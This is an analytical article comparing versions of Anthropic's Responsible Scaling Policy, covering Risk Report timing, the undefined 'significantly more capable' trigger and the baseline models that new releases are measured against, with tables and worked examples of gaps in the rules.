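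Section 3.1 of the new policy no longer decides which models get a full round of tests. It decides when Anthropic has to publish something:

- Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models.
- If Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any of those in the latest Risk Report, it publishes a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. This can be part of the system card.
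- If Anthropic determines that an internal model belongs in a Risk Report, it publishes such a discussion within 30 days.

A Risk Report must give evaluation results for each model it covers, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so a minor upgrade doesn't need a long separate analysis.

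Section 3.1 doesn't define "significantly more capable" or specify which tests to use. The 4x figure is gone, and the section's only numbers are periods of time. The section also doesn't specify whether improvements from post-training and scaffolding count. Under the ordinary meaning of the phrase, they would count, which settles the ambiguity that made Effective Compute so hard to apply to Sonnet and Opus upgrades.

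Outsiders could never check the number, because they had neither the scaling curve nor the weights, so losing it matters less than it might seem. But Anthropic's own staff could have calculated a gain of 5x and been bound by it. The phrase that replaced the number is undefined, so two employees can look at the same results and disagree without either being wrong. Opus 4.5 would have been a good example, because its biology scores were flat but its results in the trial with experts were better.

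### What changed by July

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still does not define "significantly more capable". The comparison did change, probably in version 3.3, since Anthropic described that version in May as refining its approach to updates on individual models.

| Point | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
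|---|---|---|
| What a new public model has to exceed | Every model in the latest Risk Report | Every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere |
| What Anthropic then publishes | A discussion of how the model affects the report's analysis | An analysis of the model's own relevant risks |
| Public models in the regular report | All those available at publication | All those available on a date up to 30 days before publication |
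| When an internal model needs a separate analysis | When it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models | When its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of every model already analysed |

A footnote in version 3.4 contains a calculation resembling Effective Compute. If computing power and algorithms each improve 3x in a year, their combined progress is 9x, and doubling the rate of progress would give about 81x in a year. But Anthropic uses this calculation to explain what counts as AI dramatically speeding up AI research, not what makes a new model significantly more capable than an old one.

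The change to the comparison brings back part of the problem of small steps. Suppose again that models A, B and C are each 2x ahead of the last, and that Anthropic publishes no new Risk Report in between. Suppose also that B's system card includes a risk analysis, as Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did.

| Policy | Model that C is compared with | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2 | A, the last one fully assessed | 4x | Comprehensive assessment |
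| Version 3.0 | A, the best one in the latest Risk Report | 4x | Published discussion, if Anthropic considers 4x significant |
| Version 3.4 | B, the best one with a public analysis | 2x | Separate analysis only if Anthropic considers 2x significant |

Under version 3.4, a system card with a fairly light analysis can raise the baseline for the next release. Under version 2.2, voluntary tests of B that Anthropic published would not replace A as the baseline unless they amounted to a comprehensive assessment.

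One argument for the newer rule is that once Anthropic has publicly explained B's risks, comparing C with A would partly repeat that explanation. Another is that the regular Risk Report will cover B and C soon enough to prevent small steps from going unexamined for years. How well the rule works depends on the quality of the analysis in B's card, and the policy sets no minimum standard for that analysis.

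### Comparing with the most capable model

The new test requires a model to be significantly more capable than all the models already analysed, so the comparison is with the best of them. This fixes a quirk of the old test, which compared a new model with the one Anthropic had assessed most recently, even if that was a small one. A mid-sized model can now improve greatly on its predecessor without needing a separate analysis, as long as a larger model remains ahead of it.

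Relying on a stronger model's assessment is often sensible, because if Anthropic has shown that its strongest model is safe to sell, a weaker model with the same safeguards probably is too. But the argument can fail when the weaker model has weaker safeguards. Haiku 4.5 was less capable than Opus 4.1, but Anthropic released it under ASL-2, so the analysis of Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 couldn't show that Haiku was safe with ASL-2 safeguards.

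Under version 3.4, the models already analysed can include internal ones, so the strongest may be one that the public can't use. For example, Anthropic could describe the risks of a powerful model that a few hundred employees use under close monitoring, and then sell a slightly weaker one to millions of people. The rule for separate analyses wouldn't apply to the weaker model, although far more people could misuse it. Version 3.4 compares only capability for public models, whereas for internal models it compares the risks, which would take such differences into account.

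There may also be no single strongest model. Opus 4.5 was ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on most tests but behind on one virology task. If a new model is the best at biology but only average at everything else, it is unclear whether Anthropic should call it significantly more capable.

### Which gaps remain

The biggest improvement is that a Risk Report must eventually cover every public model. If the rule had applied in 2025, a report published with Opus 4 in May would have made the next one due by 22 November, and that report would have had to include evaluation results for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have received it. Version 2.2 didn't require a new report for an exempt model.

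Outsiders can also check the schedule more easily, because they can count from the publication of one Risk Report to the next instead of guessing when Anthropic began testing the baseline. Under version 3.4, the longest gap between a model's release and its appearance in a Risk Report is about seven months. For example, if Anthropic publishes a report on 1 March that covers models available on 30 January, a model released on 31 January may not appear in one until 1 September.

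For that model, though, the report could come seven months after customers started using it. Under the old policy, Anthropic could deploy a notably more capable model without stronger safeguards only after a comprehensive assessment found that it was far enough from the next thresholds. Section 3.1 of the new policy requires only a published analysis when a significantly more capable model comes out. The people who approve Risk Reports can still stop a release, and Anthropic can test as much as it wants beforehand, but the comparison between models no longer triggers a fixed set of tests.

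Anthropic still decides by itself whether a model meets the standard, and section 3.1 doesn't require it to publish anything when it decides a model doesn't. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must review in a Risk Report whether its decisions to use certain models internally between reports still seem reasonable. The policy doesn't require a similar review of decisions that a public release was not significantly more capable.
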